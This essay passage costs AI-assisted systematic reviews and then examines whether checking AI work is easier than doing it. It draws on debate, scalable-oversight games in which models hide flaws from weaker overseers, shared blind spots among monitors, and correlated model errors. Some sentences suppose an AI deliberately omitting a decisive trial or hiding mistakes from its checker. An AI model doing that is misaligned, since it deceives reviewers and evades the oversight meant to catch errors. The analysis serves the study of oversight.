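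For Ruth and Daniel, 200 items is almost the whole table, so a large review has more to gain from checking only a sample. The six reviews in Gartlehner's comparison had 9,341 items in total, which would take about 60 hours to check at 23 seconds each. If they had been one review, a 10% audit would have taken about six hours. A team could also use one audit for several reviews if it reused the same models and instructions, and if the topics and forms were similar enough for the error rate to apply to all of them.

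Teams can also choose what to check by how much harm an error would do, which doesn't require a model to recognise its own mistakes. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, a commentary on an AI tool for writing medical guidelines, recommends checking the main outcomes of the most influential trials, borderline eligibility decisions and weak spots in the risk-of-bias ratings. It says that reviewing everything again would cancel out the time the tool saves. Mathes and colleagues make a similar argument about data extraction by humans, since many errors in descriptive details have little effect on a review's conclusions.

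In Ruth and Daniel's table, perhaps 60 of the 210 facts are used directly in the blood pressure meta-analysis: the number of people, the average change and the standard deviation for both groups in each trial. Daniel could extract those 60 himself without seeing the models' answers. This would take about 47 minutes at the average speed, though statistical results would probably take longer. Checking the disputed items among the other 150 would add about 15 minutes, for a total of roughly an hour, not much less than the 80 minutes for a quick check of everything. This approach would probably leave about eight errors among the descriptive facts, but Daniel would have his own answer to compare with the models' for every number that affects the result.

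## Adding up the hours for a whole review

Suppose Ruth and Daniel's next review starts with 5,000 records, of which 150 need to be read in full and 30 end up in the review. They could do all the work themselves, let AI do the first pass and check everything it produces, or let AI do the first pass and check only a sample where that seems safe.

### A costed example with 30 studies

The hours for the protocol, statistics and writing come from *The Impact of Systematic Review Automation Tools on Methodological Quality* (Clark, McFarlane and colleagues, 2021). Two PhD students, both new to reviewing, recorded their time on 12 of the 16 tasks in a review of supplements for kidney disease, and estimated afterwards how long the first four had taken. They took about 126 hours to reach a draft of the background, methods and results, including 25 hours spent learning the tasks. The table leaves out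 the learning time and takes its other rates from studies in earlier sections.

| Step | People only | AI, everything checked | AI, sampled checks | Main source of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and protocol | 6 h | 6 h | 6 h | Clark and colleagues |
| Search | 27 h | 23 h | 23 h | *It takes longer than you think* |
| Screening 5,000 titles and abstracts | 173 h | 87 h | 28 h | Figalová and colleagues |
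| Fetching 150 papers | 10 h | 10 h | 10 h | Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues |
| Screening 150 full papers | 25 h | 13 h | 13 h | Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues |
| Extracting data from 30 studies | 63 h | 42 h | 17 h | Gartlehner and colleagues |
| Risk of bias in 30 studies | 21 h | 8 h | 8 h | Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues; Li, Chen and colleagues |
| Synthesis, statistics and writing | 29 h | 29 h | 29 h | Clark and colleagues |
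| Setting up and testing the AI | 0 h | 19 h | 40 h | Assumed, as explained below |
| Total | 354 h | 237 h | 174 h | |

In the people-only column, two people screen every record and rate every study independently. With AI, one person does the checking, and full checking means reading all 5,000 abstracts at 1.04 minutes each and all 150 papers at five minutes each. In the search column, a two-hour review is assumed to replace five hours of building the strategy, and software is assumed to cut the translation time by about a third.

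For the sampled checks, two people first screen 600 records to test the prompts. The model then screens the other 4,400 and keeps 8%, the share that Gemini 2.0 Flash kept across the five reviews rerun by Looareesuwan and colleagues. One person reads those 352 records and a random 31% of the rejected ones. If the sample contains no relevant record, Ruth and Daniel can be 95% confident that they have at least 95% of the records worth a full reading. Gemini kept from 3% to 35% of the records in individual reviews, and at 35% the reading would take 42 hours instead of 28.

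For data extraction, the sampled route assumes that a person checks every number used in the meta-analysis (a third of the items) and a tenth of the rest. It also assumes that checking 40% of the items takes 40% of the time, which is optimistic because the checker still has to open every paper. Sampling saves no time on the full papers. With only 30 studies to find, a person would have to read more than three-quarters of the papers the model rejected to support the same claim about recall.

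The set-up hours are the least certain. They include six hours for writing screening prompts and six for writing risk-of-bias prompts, both in line with earlier studies, and seven hours for trying out the extraction form on five papers. The 600 test records add 21 hours to the sampled route. The table assumes no time is saved on writing, because it is hard to find timings for checking AI drafts like those in the study by Zou and colleagues.

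Some human rates vary a lot between sources, but the total for the three main steps is fairly stable. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites 0.9 minutes per abstract, 7 per full paper and 53 per extraction for each reviewer. With two reviewers, those rates give a total of 238 hours, compared with 261 in the table.

Full checking saves a third of the hours, and sampled checking saves about half. Most of the saving from full checking comes from having one person instead of two. Working alone without AI, Ruth would need about 230 hours for the whole review, slightly less than the 237 hours with AI. With full checking, the AI therefore mainly provides a second opinion for about seven extra hours of work. That is still worth having because a single screener misses many relevant studies.

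Screening titles and abstracts takes the largest share of the hours both in the people-only review (49%) and with full checking (37%). With sampled checks, setting up and testing the AI takes the largest share (23%).

### Why a large saving on one step shrinks

If screening titles and abstracts took no human time, the people-only total would still be 181 hours, so no screening tool could save more than 49% of the hours in this review.

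The real limit is probably lower, because the table leaves out meetings, project management, settling disagreements, writing the discussion and responding to peer reviewers. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* estimates that abstract screening takes about 25% of the person-time in a review. If that held here, a review with 173 hours of screening would take about 690 hours in total. Full checking would then save 17% of the total and sampled checking 26%.

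*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* makes a similar calculation in calendar time. It assumes that screening takes 20% of a 67.3-week review, or about 13.5 weeks. The prompts that missed the fewest relevant papers saved only 1.1 to 1.2 weeks, because they let most irrelevant papers through. The paper reports a saving of 8.4 to 8.8 weeks for prompts that excluded more papers but missed about 28% of the relevant ones. That figure seems to be the screening time left over, because screening fell from 20% of the workload to about 13%, which is a saving of 4.6 to 5 weeks. The models tested are now old, and a current one should reject more of the irrelevant papers while missing fewer relevant ones. But even a perfect model could save no more than the 13.5 weeks.

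Clark and colleagues measured the effect of automation on a real review. Two other researchers repeated six of the 16 tasks with tools from before the era of language models. Those tasks took the students who first did them 42 hours and the two researchers 12, a saving of more than 70%. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* reports that the 30 hours saved were 23.8% of the time for the whole review.

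Even that figure overstates the tools' benefit. Risk-of-bias assessment accounted for 21.5 of the 30 hours, but the second team rated only the four domains that RobotReviewer covers, while the students rated all seven. The second team also had more experience. The tools saved 1 hour 37 minutes on titles and abstracts. There was little time to save there, because the review had only 586 records and abstract screening took 4% of the students' time.

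### Twenty hours against 385

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* reports the largest time saving for most of a review. The system it tested, AgentSLR, ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and took 20 hours to process an average of 9,132 abstracts, 1,102 full papers and 395 data extractions for reviews of Ebola, Lassa fever, SARS and Zika. The paper estimates that people would need 385 hours.

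The 20 hours come from the system's logs, but nobody timed the human work. One research associate in the group that makes these reviews estimated 30 to 60 seconds per abstract, 2 to 6 minutes per full paper and a median of 30 minutes per extraction. The 385 hours use the midpoints of the two screening ranges. The low ends would give about 310 hours and the high ends about 460.

The human estimate also counts each article once, although two members of the group screen every abstract and full paper. Counting both screeners would raise the total to about 573 hours, so the comparison understates the human work on this point.

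Leaving expert checking out of the 20 hours favors the system much more, because the results clearly needed checking. When the model did both stages of screening, its recall was 0.81 measured against the experts' decisions. Six epidemiologists examined samples of the extracted data and judged between 40% and 66% of the extractions relevant, depending on the type of data. In the relevant extractions, about 80% of the details were right.

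The paper suggests a more cautious workflow, in which people screen the abstracts and the model screens the full papers. This raised recall to 0.92. People would spend 114 hours on the abstracts. If checking the extracted data took two-thirds as long as extracting them by hand, as in Gartlehner's reviews, that would add about 132 hours. The total would be about 246 hours, 36% less than the 385 hours, but it doesn't include checking the full papers that the model rejected. Neither the 20 hours nor the 385 covers the meta-analysis or writing the review.

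### What surveys of time savings count

Surveys of many studies report large savings. Abogunrin and colleagues found savings above 50% in 17 of 25 studies. The four authors work for the drug company Roche and the research contractor Cytel, and the lead author also led one of the 25 studies. Both companies would benefit from faster reviews, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. Fourteen of the studies are conference abstracts, which usually give little detail about what the timings include.

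The survey's headline figures also combine savings on single steps with savings on several steps. It lists the 30 hours that Clark and colleagues saved under abstract screening, which accounted for only 1 hour 37 minutes of the saving. Abogunrin and colleagues acknowledge that one study may have overstated its gains by leaving out the time spent preparing data and training the tool. They found no study that measured the financial savings for a whole review.

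A larger survey followed at the 2025 European meeting of ISPOR, a society for health economics. Bobrowska, Murton and colleagues, who all work for the consultancy Costello Medical, collected 56 studies in *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* and reported a median time saving of 60%. That median comes from only eight data points. Of the 56 studies, 45 concern titles and abstracts and two cover data extraction, so the median is weak evidence about whole reviews.

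The abstract also gives a median saving of 0.017 hours per study, or about one minute. "Study" probably means a record, and a person takes roughly a minute to screen one. If so, nearly all the human reading time is counted as saved in the typical result, which leaves little or no time for checking.

In *AI Time and Motion*, another abstract from the 2025 meeting, Shoughari, Hansson Hedblom and colleagues timed AI screening of 234 publications with and without human supervision. Supervised AI saved 51.4% of the time that two people needed, about as much as using one person instead of two would save. Its recall was 80.6%, compared with 88.7% for individual human reviewers. Unsupervised AI saved 81.1% of the time but found fewer than half of the relevant publications. The authors work for a consultancy and for Nested Knowledge, which sells review software.

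At the society's 2026 meeting, Gautam, Anwar and colleagues from the consultancy ConnectHEOR reported results from four reviews in *ACCELERATING LITERATURE REVIEWS WITH LARGE LANGUAGE MODELS (LLMS)*. A person working with AI was 40% to 60% more efficient on titles and abstracts and 12% to 20% more efficient on full papers. These figures are probably increases in speed, because their abstract also reports gains of up to 500%, and time savings cannot exceed 100%. A 40% to 60% increase in speed cuts the time by 29% to 38%. In the 5,000-record example, the combined gains on abstracts and full papers would save 52 to 69 hours, or 15% to 20% of the people-only total.

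### Hours recorded on real projects

The best evidence on whole reviews would come from organisations that record all the hours their staff spend on each project. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency* (Rose, Meneses‐Echavez and colleagues, 2025) uses such data for 39 reviews commissioned from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health between 2020 and early 2023. Most of the AI tools used in these reviews ranked or classified records for screening, and language models weren't yet widely available.

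| Use of AI | Reviews | Mean person-hours | Mean weeks to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 291 | 28.2 |
| As the institute's AI team recommended | 21 | 667 | 27.6 |
| In other ways | 6 | 1,158 | 36.2 |

Reviews that used AI as recommended took more than twice as many hours as reviews without it. This probably doesn't mean that AI more than doubled the work, because nobody assigned the tools at random. Rose and colleagues suggest that teams may have skipped AI on simpler, more urgent or less rigorous reviews. After adjusting for some of the differences, they estimated that recommended use multiplied the hours by 3.71. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 37.95, which is consistent with a saving of almost two-thirds, no effect or a very large increase.

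A team that doesn't trust its software enough to stop screening can spend time setting it up and save little. Some reviewers let the software rank the records, reached the point where it had apparently found all the relevant studies, and then screened thousands more by hand. Rose and colleagues counted this as non-recommended use because the AI added to the human work instead of replacing it.

A clearer answer would need far more reviews. Rose and colleagues suggest designing future studies to detect a reduction of 30% or more in person-hours, and estimate that a non-randomized study would need a few hundred reviews to do this. The savings of 17% and 26% in the 690-hour version of the example are smaller, so even a study of that size could easily miss them. According to the Research Council of Norway, the institute has a project with the University of Agder to develop, test and evaluate a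 new AI-based process for its assessments.

### When set-up costs pay off

Piloting takes about the same number of hours whether a review has 1,000 records or 40,000. *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* (Christen, Shehada and colleagues, 2026), a review protocol, describes a typical procedure. Two people independently screen 300 randomly chosen abstracts, and the team compares their decisions with the model's. If agreement is below 98%, meaning more than six disagreements, the team revises the prompts and repeats the test on another 300 abstracts.

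At 1.04 minutes per abstract, each batch takes the two people a combined 10.4 hours, not counting time spent discussing disagreements and rewriting prompts. A first search for this review returned 38,137 records, which would take two people a combined 1,320 hours or so to screen. Five batches would take 4% of that time. For Ruth and Daniel's first review, which had 1,000 records, three batches would take 90% of the time they needed to screen everything by hand.

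The next table compares screening hours for reviews of different sizes. The AI column includes six hours of prompt-writing, two batches of 300 records, and the same sampled check for 95% recall as before. It assumes that 3% of records deserve a full reading and that the model keeps 8%.

| Records | Two people, no AI | One person, no AI | AI with pilot and sampled check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 h | 17 h | 32 h |
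| 2,000 | 69 h | 35 h | 41 h |
| 3,000 | 104 h | 52 h | 47 h |
| 5,000 | 173 h | 87 h | 55 h |
| 20,000 | 693 h | 347 h | 81 h |

AI starts to save time at about 900 records compared with two people, and at about 2,500 compared with one. For the median review, with 2,928 records, it would save about 55 hours compared with two people but only about four compared with one. The AI route also gives some information about what the screening missed, whereas one person working alone would have no estimate of recall.

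Small reviews gain little from sampling. A 1,000-record review has used 600 records by the end of the pilot, and the sampled check then covers more than three-quarters of the records the model rejects from the remaining 400.

The same reasoning applies to data extraction. If set-up takes seven hours and AI saves 41 minutes per study, as in Gartlehner's reviews, a team needs 11 studies to save time overall. Ruth and Daniel's ten trials would be one too few. Compared with one person extracting alone, AI saved at most about 16 minutes per study, so the team would need at least 27 studies.

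The tables also leave out the time people need to prepare. The student screeners in the study by Figalová and colleagues spent about three hours on an introductory meeting, practice screening and discussion. The novices in the kidney review spent 25 hours learning their tasks. A team of beginners might therefore make up the time spent on AI setup sooner than these figures suggest, if the tool spared them some of that learning.

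### Updates and changes of model

A living review, which its authors update as new studies appear, can reuse the same prompts many times. Whether developing the prompts saves time depends on how many records each update adds. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes a living review with 11,939 records in the first round but only 167 and 334 in the next two. The researchers used 1,045 labelled records to develop and test their prompts for GPT-4o, now an old model. Two people would take about 36 hours to label that many records.

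In the first round, using the prompts would have saved two screeners from reading about 7,900 records, which takes roughly 270 hours, many times the 36 hours spent on labelling. In the two updates, the model cut the reading by 132 and 286 records, which saves two people 4.6 and 9.9 hours if they don't check what it rejected. A team that adopted AI only after finishing the first round by hand would therefore need about five updates to save as much time as it spent on labelling.

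Changing models can cancel these savings. Testing each new model on a fresh batch of 300 abstracts would take the team 10.4 hours, more than the model saved in either update. The first update had fewer than 300 records. A team that repeated this test at every update would never recover the time it spent.

It would take much less time to run the new model on the old labelled records and reread only those where its decisions differ from the previous model's. In the study by Figalová and colleagues, two runs of GPT-5.4 disagreed on about 8% of records. At that rate, one person would need an hour and a half to reread about 87 of the 1,045 records. Two different models might disagree more often. The old records may also make the new model look better than it is, since its developers could have trained it on the published review.

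A team can avoid repeating the test by keeping the same model. The AgentSLR paper recommends open models for living reviews partly because a team can store a copy and run the same version for years. The team would then have to do without the improvements in newer models or repeat the test to use them.

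## Whether the evidence supports the assumption that checking is easier than doing

Many plans for scalable oversight assume that checking AI work takes people less effort than doing it themselves. If so, one person could supervise far more work than they could produce, perhaps including work they could not do at all. The timings from systematic reviews test part of this assumption.

### Where the assumption comes from

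Computer science has a precise version of this idea. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given the right evidence, such as a completed grid showing that a sudoku has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, which would make them easier to check than to solve.

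Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, applied this distinction to AI training. In their analogy, P corresponds to tasks that people can demonstrate, and NP to tasks that people can only judge, such as a robot's backflip. For work too hard for people to judge, they propose a debate in which two AI models point out flaws in each other's statements and a person picks the winner. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a much larger class that covers everything a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

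One of their examples is close to the claim that a review has found every relevant study. Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. To check her total directly, the judge would have to count them all again. So Alice also says how many are below 500,000, which gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

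Checking an answer by having two programs debate it works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. In their one experiment, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

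In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues more broadly that evaluation is easier than generation in sports, consumer products, most jobs and academic research. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. The ratio of reviewing time to writing time is about 0.01, far below any ratio in the timings of systematic reviews. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

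If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree about 63% of the time, so that agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Daniel also has to find out whether each number is right, which is harder than the reviewers' job of deciding whether a paper is good enough.

Leike himself gives exceptions to the assumption that checking is easier than doing. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. He also suggests that if you suspect a hidden flaw in some code and can't safely run it, rewriting the code might be easier than finding the flaw.

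*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) measured the gap between checking and doing within a language model. It compared the average quality of the model's answers with the quality of two selected answers, the one the model rated highest out of several and the one in which its critiques found the least serious flaw. If the top-rated answer is better than the average, the model can recognise good work more reliably than it produces it. If the top-rated answer is also better than the one chosen by critiques, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't explain. On a few simple tasks, such as addition and sorting words alphabetically, critiques selected better answers than ratings did, in part because a person had checked whether each critique was valid.

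According to Leike, critiques from a model helped people find 50% more flaws than they did unaided. But he was worried that the gap between what models could detect and what they could explain did not shrink in larger models.

Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples where checking takes about as long as doing, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or tests for a program, can make checking easier. Ruth's protocol does some of this preparation for the statistics, and IQWiG did some for its search by keeping back 13 known papers to test it. But preparation also takes time, and there is no answer key for a new review.

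### An objection to the general claim

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the comparison with NP is nearly circular, because NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. One reader suggests a more familiar case, in which multiplying two large primes is easy but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard.

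The first reply to the post is that the checker doesn't have to accept hard cases. If somebody hands you a program and you can't tell whether it stops, you can ask for one that obviously does. Another reader adds that whoever does the work should supply a proof. For example, the person who multiplied the primes could hand over both.

Review software relies on the assumption that checking is easier than doing when it links each extracted number to a sentence in the paper. A reviewer can reject any value that comes without a quotation. But a quotation can't support an entry of "not reported", so the reviewer has to search the paper to check it.

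Wentworth answers that sending work back helps only if the checker notices that something is wrong. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing a problem carried a death sentence, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply is that nobody would then feel competent to write a paper either.

The data on extraction support that reply. In Gartlehner's six reviews, people who checked the AI's work ended up with slightly fewer wrong items than people who did everything themselves. An error that Daniel overlooks counts against the assumption only if he would have avoided it by extracting the data himself.

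In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies the objection to AI. He thinks most things in his house have flaws he never noticed when he bought them, and that manufacturers therefore have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate research to AI to get work with similarly hidden flaws. In the comments, he gives the example of a paper about how a protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of invented data, but can't tell from that paper alone whether the result is basically correct.

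One commenter replies that Wentworth is attacking the claim that everything is easy to evaluate, while his opponents claim only that, for many important tasks, evaluating work of a given quality takes less effort than producing it. The weaker claim is the one that cost ratios can test.

Wentworth worries about an AI that looks for flaws its checker will miss. The models in the review studies made ordinary mistakes, and nobody has reported that the models hid them on purpose. Systematic reviews are therefore a fairly easy test for the assumption. A kind of mistake that is already hard to find in these reviews would probably be harder to find if a capable system were hiding it.

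### Less time, less skill, or work beyond the checker's ability

"Checking is easier than doing" can mean that checking takes less time, that it requires less skill, or that people can recognise correct work they could not have produced. A review team that wants to save money only needs checking to take less time, but people supervising AI systems that are better than any human expert would need to recognise correct work they could not have produced.

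The evidence on time mostly supports the assumption, but only modestly. In the five main comparisons of data extraction, the ratio of checking time to production time ranged from 0.17 to 0.80, although AI made one of Gartlehner's reviews slower. Much of the saving disappears when the comparison is with one person instead of two. These ratios are much higher than in the sudoku example, where checking takes perhaps 2% of the time needed to solve the puzzle.

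Review studies have barely tested whether checking requires less skill than doing the work. A good test would ask novices and experts to do some items and check others, then see whether the gap between them was smaller when checking. In the CSIRO experiment, members of the public checked an AI's answers, but nobody asked them to find the answers themselves or compared them with experts. Data extraction may also be a poor task for this test, because in the study that Mathes and colleagues describe, the most and least experienced extractors made errors about equally often.

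There is even less evidence on whether people can recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves, because nearly all the checkers in these studies could have done the task. Babaeipour's trial of clinical research coordinators does not show that they could. For adverse events, their spreadsheets were much better when they reviewed a model's version than when they worked alone, but the model's output had scored just as well before any human review, so the coordinators could have got the same result by approving everything unread. To test this, researchers would have to give people a mixture of good and bad work, all of it beyond their own ability, and count how often they chose correctly.

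AI researchers have run tests like this with weaker models in place of people. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games. In one, a model hid a flaw in a program and another tried to spot it. In another, a model judged a debate. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, then calculated how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones, using intermediate models if that helped. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, oversight would succeed about half the time in debate and less than 15% of the time in each of the other games. It would do worse against still stronger systems.

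Those percentages come from games between models and can't be applied to people checking a review, but comparing the games is more useful. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the programming game, extra ability helped the models that hid flaws more than the models that looked for them. How well a weak checker can keep up therefore seems to depend a lot on how the task is set up.

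Checking may also become less useful as the model doing the work improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used one model, GPT-4o, to check weaker and stronger models' answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checks helped most when the answers came from models of low to medium ability.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show that the gap between checking and doing also depends on what the checker knows. They distinguish recognising a fact from recalling it, checking a calculation from doing it, and appreciating good writing from producing it. To study the gap for facts, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm the cure before they could name it. With more training, most could do both, and the gap closed.

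They then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old one and the new one. If a journal has corrected a trial's results, a model that checks a review's numbers from memory could therefore approve both the original and the corrected figure, so it should be given the corrected paper.

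### Four kinds of claim in one review

Whether checking saves effort depends a great deal on what kind of claim a person is checking. A finished review contains at least four kinds:

| Claim | What shows that it is true | What shows that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| This value is on this page | One passage | Reading the page without finding it |
| Nothing relevant was left out | Looking everywhere it could be | One relevant study |
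| This study is at low risk of bias | Reasons that informed readers accept | Sometimes one reported flaw |
| The evidence supports this conclusion | Sound work at every step, fairly weighed | One error large enough to change the result |

The gap between the work of checking and the work of doing is widest for claims that a value appears on a particular page. Most of the work of extracting a value is finding the right passage, and once that passage is cited, a checker only has to read it to confirm that the value is there. Sercombe's team took a little over a third as long to check a field as to extract it.

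The difference in effort between checking a value and extracting it shrinks when the checker must confirm that it is the value the review needs. The checker then has to look through the whole paper to make sure no other table or footnote gives a more suitable number. This is why quick checks miss wrong values that are backed by a real quotation.

Checking that a review left out nothing relevant is almost as much work as doing the screening. A single missed study would disprove the claim, but to prove it, someone has to look at everything the model rejected. Computer scientists use the term co-NP for problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof. One reader of Wentworth's post places checking that a plan contains no hidden message roughly in this class, since showing someone the plan doesn't show them that the message is absent.

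Another reader points out that checking a complete list shouldn't be harder than making one, because the checker can always make a second list and compare the two. A complete check should therefore take at most about as much work as making the list, plus a little for the comparison. Screening is consistent with this, since reading every rejected record takes about as long as one person would need to screen without AI.

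An exclusion is easy to check when the model gives a reason that one phrase in the abstract can confirm, such as that the study was on rats. Other abstracts don't say whether the trial was randomised or what the reminders were, so Daniel has to judge those records himself.

The same difficulty arises in checking "not reported" entries and in looking for missing rows in an extraction table or missing synonyms in a search. In each case, the checker is trying to establish that something isn't there.

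In published timings, checking a risk-of-bias rating, such as "this study is at low risk of bias", took between 27% and 92% as long as making one. It is less clear that people recognise the right rating when they check. The assumption requires a correct answer to recognise, and experts often disagree about which rating is correct. The clinicians in Li and Chen's study worked quickly but left more than half of the model's wrong ratings in place.

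Irving and colleagues say a written explanation might not help because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A reviewer who thinks well of a trial may therefore accept a weak case for "low risk". But people can often recognise good writing they couldn't have produced, and reviewers may recognise a good rationale in the same way. To test whether explanations help, researchers would need trials whose flaws they knew from another source, such as the trial team's own records.

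**The claim that the evidence supports the conclusion** depends on the numbers, the completeness of the search and the ratings, so checking it properly includes all the difficult checks above. The model can write "reminders lower blood pressure" in a second, but if Daniel has only that sentence, he would need something like a full review to find out whether it is true.

A wrong conclusion isn't always easy to refute, either. Finding a reversed sign in the largest trial could be enough, but more often a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence that are each a little doubtful. Irving and colleagues warn that people find such arguments hard to judge in a debate, because an opponent can successfully attack one weak point without changing the overall answer. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence. For Ruth and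 Daniel, a flaw in one of ten trials means somebody has to weigh the evidence again.

### A guarantee that allows some mistakes

Defenders of scalable oversight can reply that it may be enough to know that an AI's mistakes are rare, without proof that it made none. Other dangerous technologies are held to this kind of standard. For example, Engels and colleagues cite a US limit for aircraft of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours.

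For systematic reviews, sampling is a strong reply to the concern that models make the same mistakes. A person who reads a random sample of the rejected records can put an upper limit on the number of omissions, because records that every model overlooked are as likely to be sampled as any others.

The guarantee still depends on how well the person reading the sample recognises relevant records. In an example from the section on screening, a team with 100 relevant studies had to read 39% of the rejected records to be 95% confident of 95% recall, assuming the reader recognised every relevant record. If the reader notices only 83% of them, as Figalová's experienced reviewer did, the confidence falls to about 91%. To restore it, the team would have to read about 47% of the rejected records. The confidence would be lower still if people tend to misjudge the same abstracts that models do.

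A limit on the number of omissions also doesn't show which studies are missing. A review with 95% recall may lack only one study, but that study could change the result. In the earlier calculation with three blood pressure trials, leaving out trial C raised the estimated benefit from 1.9 points to 3.4. An AI could deliberately mislead readers by leaving out one well-chosen trial, and most samples would not include it.

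The sample needed becomes impractically large when failures are very rare. By Lijo's rule of thumb, showing that an AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checks without finding any. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours. A review can tolerate a few per cent of omissions, so it needs much less evidence than this. An AI system that could cause a disaster with one mistake might need more.

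*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) looks for formal guarantees for AI agents, which take many actions in a row. It describes a system that combines ratings from several imperfect overseers. For each action a that the agent proposes, it calculates a penalty by comparing every overseer's rating of that action with its rating of a baseline action, b:

penalty = |q₁(a) − q₁(b)| + |q₂(a) − q₂(b)| + …

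Here q₁ is the rating from overseer 1, and so on. The penalty is large if any overseer sees a big difference between the two actions. But if all of them share a blind spot, every term is close to zero and the harmful action gets almost no penalty. Adding another overseer with the same blind spot would barely change the penalty. Protecting against shared mistakes requires another method, such as tests on cases where people already know the answer.

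### A second model that looks for omissions

Another reply is that AI can do the searching. Leike points out in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. A missed study is a good example. Daniel can't quickly confirm that nothing is missing from the review, but if a second model flags record 617 as a study that belongs in it, he can read the abstract and decide in about a minute.

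In theory, a judge needs very little time for this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a debate in which Alice writes down every step of a calculation and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has s steps, the judge has to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no answer. For a million steps that is about 23 bits, nearly all of which give the location of the disputed step. This is probably the best theoretical support for the idea that people could oversee work much larger than anything they could do themselves.

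The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability and that an honest one will always find the winning move. A real second model may overlook the same study as the first, in which case it raises no objection and Daniel has nothing to check. One reader who replied to Wentworth's critics makes this point about software. People can keep fixing the problems an AI finds without learning whether to trust it when it says that everything is fine.

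When two models have both missed a study, neither has any reason to object. Work on debate has concentrated more on a different weakness. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with arguments so complicated that an honest debater can't locate the faulty step, though that debater still has a reason to object.

How often this happens depends on how many mistakes each model makes and on how much the mistakes overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of cases that both get wrong:

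p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. They tested 15 open models on true and false statements, partly by reading the models' internal activity. By one such method, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. If two screening models each missed 10% of the relevant studies, and their mistakes overlapped to the same extent, the results for a review with 1,000 relevant studies would be:

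| Pair of models | Correlation | Studies that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 10 |
| Different families | 0.26 | 33 |
| Same family | 0.36 | 42 |

A second model is useful, since the first alone would miss 100. But using both still leaves three or four times as many omissions as a team would expect if it assumed the two models' errors were unrelated.

Choosing a model from another developer may help less than the table suggests. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family. With another method of reading the models' activity, the different families did slightly worse. The models' error rates varied a lot and often mattered more than the correlation between their errors. The second model's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

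Models may also make more similar mistakes as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this among more accurate models, and also among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as capability increases. In *The Oracle’s Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is a different task from screening, but the contrast suggests that a person would be a more independent second checker than another model.

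The little evidence from screening is consistent with this. The number of studies that both Figalová's reviewer and GPT-5.4 missed was about what one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated.

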